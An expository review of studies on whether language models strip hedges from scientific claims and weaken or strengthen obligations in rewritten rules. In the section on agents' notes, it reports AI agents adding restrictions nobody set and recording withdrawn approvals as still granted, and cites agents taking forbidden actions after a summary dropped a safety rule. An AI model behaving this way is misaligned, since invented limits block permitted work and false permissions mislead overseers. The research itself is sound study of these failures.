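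Hedges can become more common even when β₃ is negative. Suppose hedges in some field were increasing by 0.3 per 1,000 words each year, and then by only 0.1. The slope has fallen by 0.2, but each year's abstracts still contain more hedges than the previous year's. To compare levels, Hubarava and Ineichen extended the old trend through 2023 and 2024 and measured how far the real figures differed from it.

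The table gives both results in standard deviations of the monthly averages before ChatGPT, a measure of how much those averages normally varied.

| Preprints | Hedges: change in slope, per year | Hedges: 2023–24 level against projection | Certainty markers: 2023–24 level against projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | −1.31 | +0.09 | +3.43 |
| Statistics | −0.98 | −0.89 | +1.50 |
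| Quantitative biology | −0.56 | −0.94 | +2.46 |
| medRxiv | +0.81 | +0.91 | +1.98 |

Every figure except +0.09 is statistically significant. But averages over many papers vary little from month to month, so a change of one standard deviation may amount to very few words.

The AI preprints had the largest downward change in slope, yet in 2023 and 2024 they contained about as many hedges as the old trend predicted. If hedging had started to fall below that trend at the estimated pace in November 2022, it would have averaged about 1.5 standard deviations below it in those two years. Either hedges first became more common and then declined, or most of the decline came in 2025 and early 2026.

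Jang and colleagues found fewer hedges and no more assertive verbs in conference papers, whereas Hubarava and Ineichen found the expected number of hedges and more certainty markers in preprints. A late decline could explain part of the difference, because the conference papers run to 2025. A decline that began before ChatGPT could also explain part of it, because it would lower the later average for the conference papers but would already be part of the projection for the preprints. The studies also use different word lists. Jang and colleagues count "achieve" and "outperform" as assertive, although these verbs mostly report how well a system did.

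In medRxiv, hedges and certainty markers both rose above their projections. Hubarava and Ineichen conclude that their results do not support a universal shift towards assertiveness. The medical projection is the least reliable of the four because it uses less than three and a half years of data, most of them from the Covid-19 pandemic. A trend from those years may not reliably predict how researchers would have written medical abstracts in 2024.

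*What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (Cokyasar, 2026) used a similar method, with a separate term for the acute phase of the pandemic, on 1.8 million articles from 256 engineering journals. About two thirds of the articles had usable abstracts. From March 2023 to December 2025, words that soften a claim were 13% less common than projected, and words that strengthen one were 20% more common. The strengthening words include "substantially" and "significantly", which often describe the size of an effect or the result of a statistical test, so the hedges are clearer evidence about certainty.

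### Abstracts that models probably influenced

If models caused the decline, it should be largest in the abstracts they helped write. Sanger and Maurer (2026), in *Have Large Language Models "Enhanced" the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?*, tested this on 149,452 abstracts the American Society of Civil Engineers published between 2000 and 2025.

They began by finding stylistic words that had become much more common than expected from their earlier trends. From these they selected nine common words, such as "enhance" and "offer", and 69 rare ones, such as "underscore". They counted an abstract as probably influenced by a model if it contained at least two words from each group. This rule picked out 11.9% of the abstracts from 2024 and 18.8% of those from 2025, 1,701 in total. It also picked out 1.5% of the abstracts from 2022, nearly all of which predate ChatGPT.

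Hedges per sentence dropped noticeably from about 2024, mostly in the 1,701 selected abstracts. The remaining abstracts showed a smaller decline. Sanger and Maurer suggest that some of these were also written with a model's help but contained too few of the telltale words to be selected.

This is the most direct evidence that the decline in published hedging is connected to models, but the selection rule may exaggerate the connection. One of the nine common words is "demonstrate", and an author who writes that results "demonstrate" something has less need for "suggest", which the study counts as a hedge. The rule could therefore favour confidently worded abstracts, whether or not a model helped write them.

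Sanger and Maurer could have checked this using the 895 abstracts from 2000 to 2022 that the same rule had picked out, since models could hardly have played a part in those. If those abstracts also contained few hedges, the telltale words would simply tend to appear in confident writing. But Sanger and Maurer left them out of the analysis of style.

### Other explanations

Hedging was already declining in at least one prominent journal before ChatGPT appeared. *Promoting research by reducing uncertainty in academic writing* (Yao, Wei and Wang, 2023) examined hedging in *Science*. According to the summary in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026), the study counted hedging words in 2,652 articles from 1997 to 2021, found a decline, and linked it to an increasingly promotional style of science writing. One journal can't show what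 was happening at machine-learning conferences, but if a similar decline was under way there, some of the 22.8% fall would have happened without ChatGPT.

Projecting the old trend forward accounts for a steady decline, but not for one that was already speeding up. Hubarava and Ineichen therefore reran their analysis with false break dates in January of 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2021. The false dates often produced changes in the same direction, which suggests earlier drift, but the real date produced the largest change in 19 of 20 comparisons. This supports a break around November 2022 for the five features they show, which include word length and the use of "moreover" but not hedging.

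The abstracts' topics and authors have also changed. NeurIPS contributed 2,751 papers to the conference dataset for 2021 and 5,286 for 2025. Hedging varies by field, and Thelwall cites studies in which native English speakers hedged more than Vietnamese researchers and used a wider range of hedges than Serbian ones. Hedging in a conference's abstracts could therefore fall because the conference attracted different authors or more work on a particular topic, even if nobody changed how they write. Jang and colleagues did not adjust for topic. Hubarava and Ineichen found that the broader changes in style were not confined to one topic, but their published breakdown by topic doesn't include hedging.

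All four studies count words from lists, so they cannot tell whether a word is used as a hedge in a particular sentence. *SciZoom*, for example, treats "indicate" as a hedge. *Recognizing speculative language in biomedical research articles* contrasts a sentence in which an empty table cell "indicates" that the researchers did not run a query with a tentative one in which a missing protein "indicates" that another protein is necessary. If researchers used "indicate" less often to describe their tables, the count would fall even though their claims were just as cautious.

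Abstracts also don't represent whole papers. Thelwall had a language model rate how strongly articles in eight journals stated their main result, and in six of the journals the discussion section was the most cautious part. Authors who remove a hedge from the abstract may keep it in the discussion. None of the four studies reports a trend for hedges in full papers.

Jang and colleagues cite an estimate that models had substantially modified 22.5% of computer science abstracts by September 2024. If that share applied to the whole later period, a rough calculation suggests that models would have had to delete practically every hedge in the abstracts they had modified to cause the 22.8% fall in hedges at machine-learning conferences by themselves. If they deleted four in ten, which is close to how often models dropped expressions of certainty or doubt in Du and colleagues' medical documents,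 they would have had to edit about 57% of all abstracts.

Such widespread editing is possible, because estimates based on unusual vocabulary can miss light editing, and some are explicitly minimums. For example, *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) concluded that models processed "at least 13.5%" of biomedical abstracts from 2024. Cokyasar cites an August 2025 survey in which 84% of 2,430 researchers said they used AI tools in their work, though not necessarily for writing. People may also have picked up the style of models without using one. The timing and the engineering abstracts make it likely that models contributed to the decline, but these studies can't establish how much of it models caused.

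### From averages to individual texts

An abstract may lack hedges because the author had strong evidence, an editor wanted shorter sentences or a model deleted "may". The published version looks the same in each case. Changes also cancel out in the totals when models remove a hedge from one abstract and add one to another. Even from a clear fall in the average, an author therefore can't predict what a model will do to a particular paragraph. The newest abstracts in these studies date from April 2026, so the averages mostly reflect earlier models.

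In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) compared language technology papers from before and after ChatGPT's release, 37,760 in all. They also looked at individual rewrites by having GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 passages from papers published in 2022, using prompts that their colleagues and students often used, such as "Please polish the following text".

They report no overall measure of hedging. Their word tables cover nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, so the tables probably leave out the most common hedges, "may", "might" and "could". Among the words they do list, "possible" fell from 351 to 159 uses per million words in GPT-3.5's versions. "Show" fell from 1,553 to 661, while "demonstrate" rose from 351 to 954. *SciZoom* counts both verbs as assertive, so replacing one with the other would not change its assertive total, which may be one reason that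 total barely changed.

In the study, GPT-3.5 cut "usually" from 237 to 33 uses per million words, and the word fell from 161 to 107 uses per million in published papers. The drop in published papers is what one would expect if authors were using models to polish their text. But "usually" limits how often something is true more than how certain it is, and GPT-3.5 is an old model.

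## Do models weaken obligations?

When writing from scratch, models use fewer obligation words than people do. It is unclear whether they also weaken the rules in a text they are given, because nobody appears to have published an experiment that counts how often they weaken rules and how often they strengthen them. Studies of laws, medical guidelines, privacy policies and AI agents' notes offer only examples and partial counts, and several of these show models making rules stricter.

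### Obligation words in text written from scratch

Hart and colleagues compared human and model texts in several genres. The table gives the combined rate of their seven obligation forms per 10,000 words.

| Texts | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Narratives based on *New York Times* articles | 13.5 | 9.9 (GPT-4o) |
| Questions and answers | 29.2 | 21.8 (ChatGPT) |
| Short fiction | 25.7 | 7.6 (GPT-4o), 9.7 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
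| Student essays | 52.9 | 25.3 (GPT-4o) |
| Personal advice | 47.9 | 13.0 to 23.1 (eleven models) |
| Replies to "Am I the Asshole?" posts | 51.0 | 11.9 to 33.5 (eleven models) |

The last row comes from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The paper's main text gives 13.0 as the lowest rate for any model in the two advice settings, but its detailed results show 11.9 for Mistral-7B on the forum posts. In a separate benchmark covering ten genres and eight models, people again used more obligation words than the models did, averaging 23.6 per 10,000 words compared with 14.1.

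The fiction and the essays provide the best comparison because each human text is paired with one a model wrote for the same prompt, so differences in topic can't explain any gap. There were 150 pairs in each genre. After allowing for length and prompt, GPT-4o's rate was 0.48 times the human rate in the essays and 0.30 times in the fiction. In the fiction, Claude's was 0.38 times the human rate.

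The human text had the higher rate in only 57% of the essay pairs and 55% of the fiction pairs. Many of the other pairs were ties in which neither text contained any of the seven forms, and more than half of GPT-4o's stories contained none. Much of the difference in the averages came from a minority of human texts that used obligation words heavily.

Models use many words more or less often than people do, so Hart and colleagues also checked whether obligation words stood out. They compared GPT-4o's use of the 300 most frequent words with human use. As a group, the obligation words ranked at the 3.7th percentile, so GPT-4o underused them more than it did about 96% of the 300 words.

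Some of the human texts were unusual. The essay writers were American eighth and tenth graders taking timed tests, and adults may write differently. In the advice comparison, the researchers excluded responses shorter than 50 words, which removed nearly half of the human responses but almost none of the model ones.

Another problem with the forum posts is that the community had judged every poster to be in the wrong. A commenter who agrees with that verdict has a reason to write "you should apologise", but there is no reason for a model's reply to say so if it supports the poster. Part of the gap could therefore come from different judgements about what the poster should do, rather than from softer wording.

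### Fewer uses of "have to", more of "must"

The totals also hide large differences between words. These are the average rates per 10,000 words in the narratives and the question-and-answer texts:

| Form | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| should | 6.1 | 4.6 |
| have to | 5.3 | 1.7 |
| has to | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| had to | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| need to | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| must | 2.5 | 3.4 |

"Must" and "need to" made up about a third of the obligation words in the human texts and more than half in the models' texts. This is the opposite of what we would expect if models simply tended to use weaker obligations, since they would then avoid "must" first and use "should" more.

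Hart and colleagues therefore describe the gap as largely a difference of register, the style of language that suits a situation. Models favour the formal "must" and "need to", which are common in instructions, over the conversational "have to". One fiction prompt was about a mother whose daughter seems to be turning into a Disney princess. In the human story, a character cries "I have to! I have to, for my own safety!" In GPT-4o's story, a character says "we really need to talk about these proposals". GPT-4o's line is calmer, but it still presents the conversation as necessary.

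Models also use more formal wording for negatives, but replacing "can't" with "cannot" does not weaken a ban. People used "can't" 4.9 times per 10,000 words and models 0.9 times, while models used "cannot" slightly more often than people did (1.2 compared with 0.7).

Register doesn't explain all of the differences. In the fiction, both GPT-4o and Claude used "must" and "need to" less often than people did. In the student essays, GPT-4o used "need to" 0.3 times per 10,000 words, compared with 7.7 for the pupils. Models may also express fewer obligations in these genres. The counts can't show whether they do, because they leave out wording such as "talk to your sister first", which directs the reader without using any of the seven forms.

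### What happens to rules that are already in a text?

Published examples from privacy policies mostly show models making a company's promises stronger. Dewri (2025), in *Interpretation Gaps in LLM-Assisted Comprehension of Privacy Documents*, warns that models can overstate a company's obligations by changing "might" or "could" to "must" or "will", or by leaving out exceptions. Dewri tested GPT-4o on the privacy policy of IEEE, an engineering association. When asked whether users could opt out of data collection, GPT-4o said they could, using the unsubscribe option in IEEE's messages. The policy offered that option only for stopping the messages. GPT-4o had given IEEE a duty it never accepted, without adding "must" or any other obligation word.

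Dewri also asked GPT-4o whether IEEE would comply with a request to erase personal data. The model began with "Yes" and left out the legal exceptions, but listed them when Dewri added "Provide a comprehensive answer" to the question. Dewri doesn't report how often such errors occur. *Helping Johnny Make Sense of Privacy Policies with LLMs* (2025) found omissions in 12 of the 368 model answers it examined. But an omission can either remove a duty or, by leaving out an exception, make it stricter.

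Medical guidelines are a useful test because many grade their advice. Under GRADE, a widely used system, a panel labels each recommendation strong or conditional. In the *Allergic Rhinitis and Its Impact on Asthma (ARIA)-EAACI Guidelines*, "we recommend" marks a strong recommendation and "we suggest" a conditional one. In a research paper, "suggest" is usually a hedge about evidence, but here it indicates how much freedom doctors have. A model that removed this apparent hedge by writing "we recommend" would turn conditional advice into strong advice.

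*Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses*, which concerns four European guidelines on colorectal endoscopy, warns that models may present weak recommendations as definitive clinical advice. *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* found a different kind of error, in which the model failed to endorse recommendations that the guidelines made. GPT-4o-mini answered 94% of questions about American Heart Association guidelines correctly, and 115 of its 158 errors concerned weak positive recommendations. Its precision was 1.00, so it practically never endorsed anything that the guidelines did not.

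This looks more like discounting weak advice than overselling it, but the test was unlikely to catch overselling. The model's accuracy and its recall (the share of positive items it recognised) were both 94%, which suggests that "yes" was the correct answer to the vast majority of questions. Even a correct "yes" can also present conditional advice as firm.

Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) built a much larger benchmark, described in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*. They extracted 32,155 recommendations and recorded the strength of each, which a better test would need. They then tested whether eight models recognised the recommendations in conversations and followed them. The models followed them in 22% to 63% of cases. The scores don't show whether a model that followed a recommendation also conveyed its strength.

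There is evidence that models change obligations and permissions in legal texts, but it is unclear whether they tend to weaken or strengthen them. *Evaluating the translation of deontic and epistemic modal expressions in legal texts* (Su, Kwok and Liu, 2026) compared human and GPT-4 translations of 50 Hong Kong judgments and found more shifts in modality (the expression of certainty, obligation and permission) in GPT-4's. The study's abstract does not give the direction of these shifts. More shifts do not necessarily mean weaker duties, because the study looked at changes in the type of modality as well as its strength.

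It can be hard to tell whether a rewrite weakens or strengthens an obligation, even in a single sentence. Zimina-Poirot, Gledhill and Bouyé (2025), in *Towards Clear, Simple, and Inclusive Legal Language*, had ChatGPT reword a clause from Britain's Equality Act. The clause allows different treatment by age if the person responsible can "show" that it is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". In ChatGPT's version, the person has to "prove" that they had "a good reason" and that their actions were "fair and reasonable". "Prove" sounds stricter than "show", but "a good reason" sounds easier to satisfy than proportionality. A count of obligation words would show no change, since neither version contains any of the seven forms. Citizens Advice, a British charity, had also written "a good enough reason" in its explanation of the law, so people loosen wording in this way too.

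### Restrictions and permissions in agents' notes

The closest thing to a count of both weakened and strengthened obligations comes from research on AI agents. An agent working on a long task can run out of room for its history, so it writes a summary and continues from that. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) gave two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, simulated office and coding tasks. Each task had a hidden list of which actions were allowed, forbidden or subject to approval, so Chu could check the summaries for invented restrictions and false permissions.

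| Model | Summaries | With an invented restriction | With a false permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1,044 | 13 (1.2%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1,094 | 26 (2.4%) | 14 (1.3%) |

In one case, gpt-oss-20b tried to publish to the wrong place and was refused. It then wrote in its summary that the next instance must get explicit approval before publishing the release notes, although the task allowed publishing them without approval. In another case, a colleague approved a change and later withdrew the approval, but the summary still listed the change as approved.

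Both models invented restrictions more often than permissions, which is the opposite of softening. The true rates are uncertain because two AI readers checked only the summaries that a program had flagged, and Chu counted a case only when both agreed. An author who labelled 60 items without AI help found more errors than the AI readers did, and agreed with them only modestly (κ = 0.38).

The count also covers only statements that a model added. Chu's figures would not include a real approval requirement that a summary left out or reduced to a suggestion. Chu cites other work in which agents took forbidden actions after a summary had dropped a safety rule, so the low rate of false permissions doesn't mean that rules usually survive. The summaries of research abstracts that Peters and Chin-Yee examined gained and lost recommendations at similarly low rates, but those counts don't cover changes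 in a recommendation's strength.

### How existing checks could miss a weakened rule

Researchers who simplify legal texts check whether the meaning is preserved, but their methods are not designed to measure the strength of obligations separately. Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues (*JUDGEBERT*, 2025) argue that legal meaning needs its own measure because ordinary synonyms can differ in law. In Quebec, for example, a bicycle is a vehicle but not an automobile. They define the preservation of legal meaning as how well a text conveys the legal details and exceptions without misrepresenting the law.

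Five law students applied this definition to 297 French insurance passages that GPT-4 Turbo had simplified. They first decided whether a simplification was accurate, imprecise or off-track, which set a maximum score. They then took off one point for each error of four kinds:

- **Hallucination:** a fact that the original doesn't contain.
- **Omission:** an essential fact that the simplification leaves out.
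- **Inconsistency:** different words for the same legal term.
- **Confusion:** a mismatch with the source, such as changing when a customer has to report a claim.

A change from "must report" to "should report" would probably count as a confusion. It could then lower the score by one point, the same as a switch between "automobile" and "vehicle", and the final score would not show which error had occurred. The students also agreed very little about the scores (Krippendorff's α of 0.10). Beauchemin and colleagues attribute this partly to the room for interpretation in law, but such low agreement makes the scores unreliable for detecting small changes in a duty.

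Automatic scores have a different weakness. Beauchemin and colleagues tested whether such scores gave 100% to identical sentences and 0% to unrelated ones. Their own metric passed, while the existing ones they tested did not. A weakened rule is a harder case, because the two sentences are almost identical. Take this invented example:

- Tenants must give the landlord written notice at least thirty days before moving out.
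- Tenants should give the landlord written notice at least thirty days before moving out.

The sentences share 13 of their 14 words, so a score based on shared words would be about 93%. ROUGE, a common measure of summaries, works roughly this way. *Decode the Law* (Rabbani, Roy and colleagues, 2026) used it on more than 6,000 pairs of original and simplified legal passages, along with two other similarity measures and a score for hallucinations. None of these measures distinguishes a lost duty from a harmless change of wording.

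A program that tests entailment, meaning whether one sentence follows from another, seems better suited. "Tenants may give notice" does not imply that they have to. But the neural network in *Detecting Logical Relation In Contract Clauses* (2021) often classified "shall" and "may" clauses as implying each other. It gave higher scores when the starting clause contained "shall", so it detected part of the difference. The network is old, and current models may do better, but anyone using an entailment check on rules would need to test it on pairs of "shall" and "may" clauses first.

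Tests of this kind exist for translation, but they cover only part of the scale. *ACES* (2022) checks whether automatic measures of translation quality detect swapped or deleted modal verbs. It covers "must" but not "shall", "should" or the "may" that gives permission. A measure could therefore pass the test and still fail to detect that a translation had turned a duty into a recommendation.

*Cross-Lingual Legal QA for Vietnamese Labour Law* (2026) takes a more promising approach. It checks modality, exceptions and completeness as separate dimensions of answers about Vietnamese law, so an error in "must" or "may" can be recorded without being hidden in a general accuracy score. However, the method is for question answering and would need adapting for rewrites.

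Asking users whether a rewrite lost anything is also unreliable. In *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions* (2026), participants reviewed software requirements that a model had revised. In their comments, they praised clearer and more precise wording 13 times, and only a few reported lost meaning. One of those few said the model had replaced words that should have stayed. But a reader who finds a sentence clearer can easily miss a change from "shall" to "should".

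### An experiment that would measure the direction

A direct test would start with sentences that differ only in how binding they are. The following set is invented.

| Source | Weaker rewrite | Equally strong rewrite | Stronger rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants must send the notice by post. | Tenants should post the notice. | Tenants are required to post the notice. | None on this scale |
| Tenants should send the notice by post. | Tenants may post the notice. | Tenants are advised to post the notice. | Tenants must post the notice. |
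| Tenants may send the notice by post. | None on this scale | Tenants can post the notice. | Tenants should post the notice. |

As with hedged and confident findings, the mix of sentences affects the result, because on this scale a "must" can only become weaker and a "may" can only become stronger. Suppose a law contains 80 sentences with "must" and 20 with "may", and a model changes one in ten of each to "should". It weakens eight rules and strengthens two, which looks like a bias towards weaker rules even though the model changes both kinds at the same rate. Researchers would need equal numbers of each kind, and separate results for each. Sentences with "should" would be the most informative, because they can become weaker or stronger.

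Each model would then paraphrase, simplify, summarise, polish and translate the same sentences. The study should report results for each task separately because the request can affect whether a model weakens or strengthens the wording, as Liao and colleagues found for scientific claims. People with relevant training should do the same tasks, since a human editor may also change "shall" to "should" when asked for friendlier language.

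Using invented sentences would give researchers control, but they should also include real rules. The guideline recommendations that Tan and colleagues collected already have strength labels. Software requirements are another good source of real rules. *ReqSeek* (2026), which describes a system for finding requirements in documents, explains that the international standard ISO 29148 uses "shall", "should", "may" and "will" to signal a requirement's status, with "shall" for mandatory ones.

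Some rules in the experiment should contain an exception, such as "unless the landlord agrees to email". The scoring should have one category for rewrites that keep "must" but drop the exception, which makes the rule stricter, and another for rewrites that drop the whole rule. Without these categories, the experiment would repeat the gaps in the existing counts. Including a few sentences such as "the tenant must be away", where "must" expresses an inference, would show whether the scoring confuses certainty with obligation.

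The scoring should not depend on a list of words. An LLM judge could also rely too heavily on particular words. *Deontological Keyword Bias* reports that when obligation words were replaced with weaker expressions, models became much less likely to identify an obligation, even in sentences about genuine duties. A judge might therefore report a lost duty when a rewrite had only changed its wording.

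Human readers could agree more often than the law students did if they were asked a more concrete question. Each reader could see one version of the rule and decide whether a tenant who sends the notice by email has broken the rule, needs a good reason, or was free to choose. These answers correspond roughly to MUST, SHOULD and MAY in internet standards. If models replaced "have to" with "must" and readers' answers stayed the same, the models would have changed only the register. If more readers of the rewrites than of the originals thought the tenant was free to choose, the models would have weakened the rule.

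## Does training on human preferences cause these shifts?

Training on human preferences is probably one reason models remove hedges, but the evidence comes from models answering questions, not rewriting text. The evidence on obligations is even weaker. The defensive revisions by recent GPT versions go in the opposite direction, so a general preference for confident answers can't explain them.

### How a small preference can become a strong habit

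A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Developers call the result a base model. It simply continues a text, so they next train it on example requests and answers, a stage known as supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) often follows, in three steps:

1. The model writes at least two answers to the same request, and people choose the one they prefer.
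2. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to give each answer a score (its reward).
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the kinds of answer that score well more likely. A penalty limits how far the model can move from its starting point.

The penalty matters because a reward model is an imperfect guide to what people want. Without the penalty, the language model could drift towards strange text that happens to score well.

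The scores have a precise meaning. If answers A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, the reward model's estimate of how often people prefer A is:

> P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual training method, which adjusts the scores to give a high probability to the answers people chose. The probability that people choose one answer over another depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, people are equally likely to choose either answer, and if they differ by 0.2, people choose the higher-scoring answer about 55% of the time.

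In the third step, training tries to maximise:

> average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the model's probabilities have changed, and β sets the cost of changing them. The ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of every answer by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The rescaling cancels out when we compare two kinds of answer whose rewards differ by Δr:

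> new odds = old odds × exp(Δr / β)

Here is an example with invented numbers. Before RLHF, a model drops the hedge in 20% of its paraphrases, so the odds of dropping it are 0.25. Raters prefer paraphrases without the hedge 55% to 45%, so these score 0.2 higher than equally good paraphrases that keep it. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds by exp(0.2/0.1), which is about 7.4. The new odds are about 1.85, so the model now drops the hedge in about 65% of its paraphrases.

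The result depends heavily on β and on what people prefer. These figures are also invented, and all start from 20%:

| How often people prefer the version without the hedge | Hedges dropped after training, β = 0.5 | Hedges dropped after training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 52.5% (Δr = 0.1) | 23% | 40% |
| 55% (Δr = 0.2) | 27% | 65% |
| 45% (Δr = −0.2) | 14% | 3% |

The last row shows that RLHF does not inherently favor dropping or keeping hedges. If people slightly preferred the hedge, the same training would make the model almost never drop it.

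Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alternative, trains the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Its ideal solution has the same form, and 0.1 is a realistic value for β. *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (2026) calls 0.1 the standard default and warns that smaller values risk over-optimisation. Real training doesn't reach the ideal solution, and removing a hedge also changes other things, such as the length of the answer. So although the formula explains how a slight preference can have a large effect, it can't predict how many hedges a particular model will drop.

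Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, found a real preference of about the size in the table's first row. They had the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 (3B) continue 9,853 biomedical abstracts, then listed the words that the tuned version used more. "Underscore", for example, was 29 times as common. They then showed pairs of abstracts of similar length and content, one with many of these words and one with few, to people from the Global South, where AI companies often recruit raters. The participants chose the version with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

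This fits the idea that training enlarges slight preferences but doesn't prove it, because the tuned version of Llama had also gone through other kinds of training. The researchers also chose pairs for their large differences in vocabulary, so the preference for any single word is probably smaller than 52.4%.

### Preference training makes answers more confident

The best-known evidence about hedges themselves comes from 2023 models. Zhou and colleagues compared three members of the GPT-3 family: a base model, a version with SFT and a version with RLHF. When answering multiple-choice questions, the first two used more hedges than certainty markers, while the RLHF version did the reverse. The base and chat versions of LLaMA-2 differed in the same way, but the chat versions had received both SFT and RLHF, so that comparison can't separate their effects.

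Zhou and colleagues then examined an open reward model from OpenAssistant. They used it to score replies to questions about the capitals of countries, including replies that used 30 common expressions of confidence. The average reward was 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for replies with certainty markers and −1.86 for replies with hedges.

The human choices behind such reward models were much less lopsided. In four sets of comparisons, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. People chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones, and plain texts 9% more often than texts with certainty markers. This preference for plain texts could teach a model to change "may reduce" to "reduces", but it doesn't explain why Gemini changed "We show" to "Our analysis proves" in one paraphrase.

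Raters may also have rejected hedged texts because they were wrong or unhelpful, rather than because they were hedged. A person who writes "I think it's" may be less likely to know the answer. To rule this out, researchers have to vary only the confidence. Leng and colleagues did this by adding a random confidence score, either low (0 to 3) or high (7 to 10), to identical answers. The reward models they tested consistently gave the high-confidence version a higher reward, even when people had rejected the answer.

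Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, got a similar result with words instead of numbers. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before some answers and tested five reward models. Ideally, the scores should fall in this order:

> correct and direct ≥ correct and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and direct

All five models instead tended to score direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%. One of the five was the OpenAssistant model from the 2024 study. The other four were newer, and one of them led a major ranking of reward models, so the lower scores for hedging were not limited to one early system.

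Retraining models with a different reward gives evidence that the reward causes their high confidence. Leng and colleagues first compared models from before and after preference training. When asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 10, the later versions gave mostly high scores, while the earlier ones gave a wider range. The researchers then retrained a reward model to favour high confidence in the answers people had chosen and low confidence in the ones they had rejected. A language model trained with this corrected reward model was better calibrated than one trained with the original, even when both were trained with the same requests to state their confidence, so the difference must come from the reward. However, the study measured confidence scores at the end of an answer, which are different from hedges such as "may" within a sentence.

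Studies that follow a model from one training stage to the next show that "post-training" is too broad a label, because its stages have different effects. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 22,267 factual questions to five base models and their instruction-tuned versions. They counted wrong answers to which the model had assigned an average probability of at least 0.95 per token (a word or part of a word). These errors became 10 to 35 times as common after post-training. In Qwen3 (8B), for example, they rose from 50 to 1,768. In a Llama model with public checkpoints (saved versions from each stage), SFT concentrated probability on fewer answers, and preference training then widened the gap between the model's top answer and its alternatives.

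Those probabilities don't show how certain an answer sounds, because a model can assign a high probability to "may" as its next word. Later training doesn't always make answers bolder, either. In *Stick to What You Know* (2026), training the open model OLMo 3 (7B) with DPO led it to make more factual claims that the evidence supported, but also to refuse to answer more often. Further reinforcement learning made its claims more accurate.

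None of these studies asked a model to rewrite text. This matters because an answer to a question needs a level of certainty that the question doesn't supply, while a paraphrase can take its level from the source. "I'm not entirely sure" may annoy someone asking for the capital of Mauritania, but the same person could still prefer a paraphrase of a medical report that keeps the word "possibly" over one that drops it, if they can see the original and notice the omission.

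### Other explanations for lost hedges

All five models in Belem and colleagues' main experiment had gone through post-training. The researchers suggest that preference training may have caused the inflation they found, but say that existing studies don't establish this. They did test several other explanations.

One possible explanation is that models have learned to write like science journalists, who often remove hedges from findings. This could explain openings such as "Scientists have discovered", but the models' news versions changed certainty roughly two to three times as often as the human-written ones. Copying the average journalist would not produce such high rates, although models could have learned to exaggerate the style. News conventions also can't explain why certainty rises when models paraphrase scientific findings or X-ray reports.

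Shortening explains only part of the inflation. Certainty often rose even in news versions about as long as their sources, and rewriting as news still made inflation more likely after Belem and colleagues adjusted for the change in length, the similarity in meaning and the model used.

A third possibility is that models strengthen claims they believe and weaken claims they doubt. Belem and colleagues asked the models about each scientific claim and combined their stance and certainty into one score, from opposition to support. If belief drove the changes, claims with more support should have gained more certainty, but the correlation was slightly negative, at about −0.1. A single score may not capture everything a model has learned about a claim, but this result makes it unlikely that most of the inflation comes from models removing doubt they judge needless.

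Random word choice doesn't explain these shifts either. Models normally choose each word partly by chance, but when Belem and colleagues made them always choose the most likely word, the distortion rate on scientific text rose by 9% to 20%, and most of the additional changes increased certainty. The most likely wording was therefore often more certain than the source. This is consistent with preference training, which makes favoured wording more likely, but a base model could have learned the same tendency from its training text.

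*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how models express doubt, reports that biases can enter through the original training text, the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or the preference data. It also reports that the use of hedges and similar markers varies between subject areas in the training text. Models may have learned that certain kinds of text sound confident, and then apply that style regardless of the source's wording.

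Peters and Chin-Yee offer two explanations for why models broaden findings. Models may inherit the habit from human experts, who also generalise too widely, for example from Western samples to all people, as Chin-Yee points out in Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*. Raters may also prefer broader claims, but neither researcher tested this.

### Formal training text or alignment?

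For obligation words, Hart and colleagues favour the explanation that models pick up these habits from their training text. Much of that text is books, documentation and edited web pages, which suit "must" and "cannot" better than "have to" and "can't". The gap between models and people follows this pattern in some genres. The models' overall rates of obligation words also fell within or below the range for books published since 1920, while the rates for people, who were mostly writing informally, were at or above the top of that range.

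A simple version of this account fails a further test. Hart and colleagues measured how the frequency of each obligation word changed in American books between 1960 and 2019. If models follow published prose, they should use words that have become more common in books about as often as people do, and underuse words that have become less common. For the seven obligation forms, the correlation between a word's change in books and models' use of it relative to people's was −0.31, the opposite of the predicted direction. For example, "have to" has become more common in books in recent decades, yet models use it much less than people do. For nine negative forms such as "cannot" and "should not", the correlation was 0.26, in the predicted direction.

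There are so few words that one or two could change either result, and Hart and colleagues treat the correlations only as descriptions. A change over sixty years is also an indirect measure of formality, so comparing today's formal and informal writing would be a better test.

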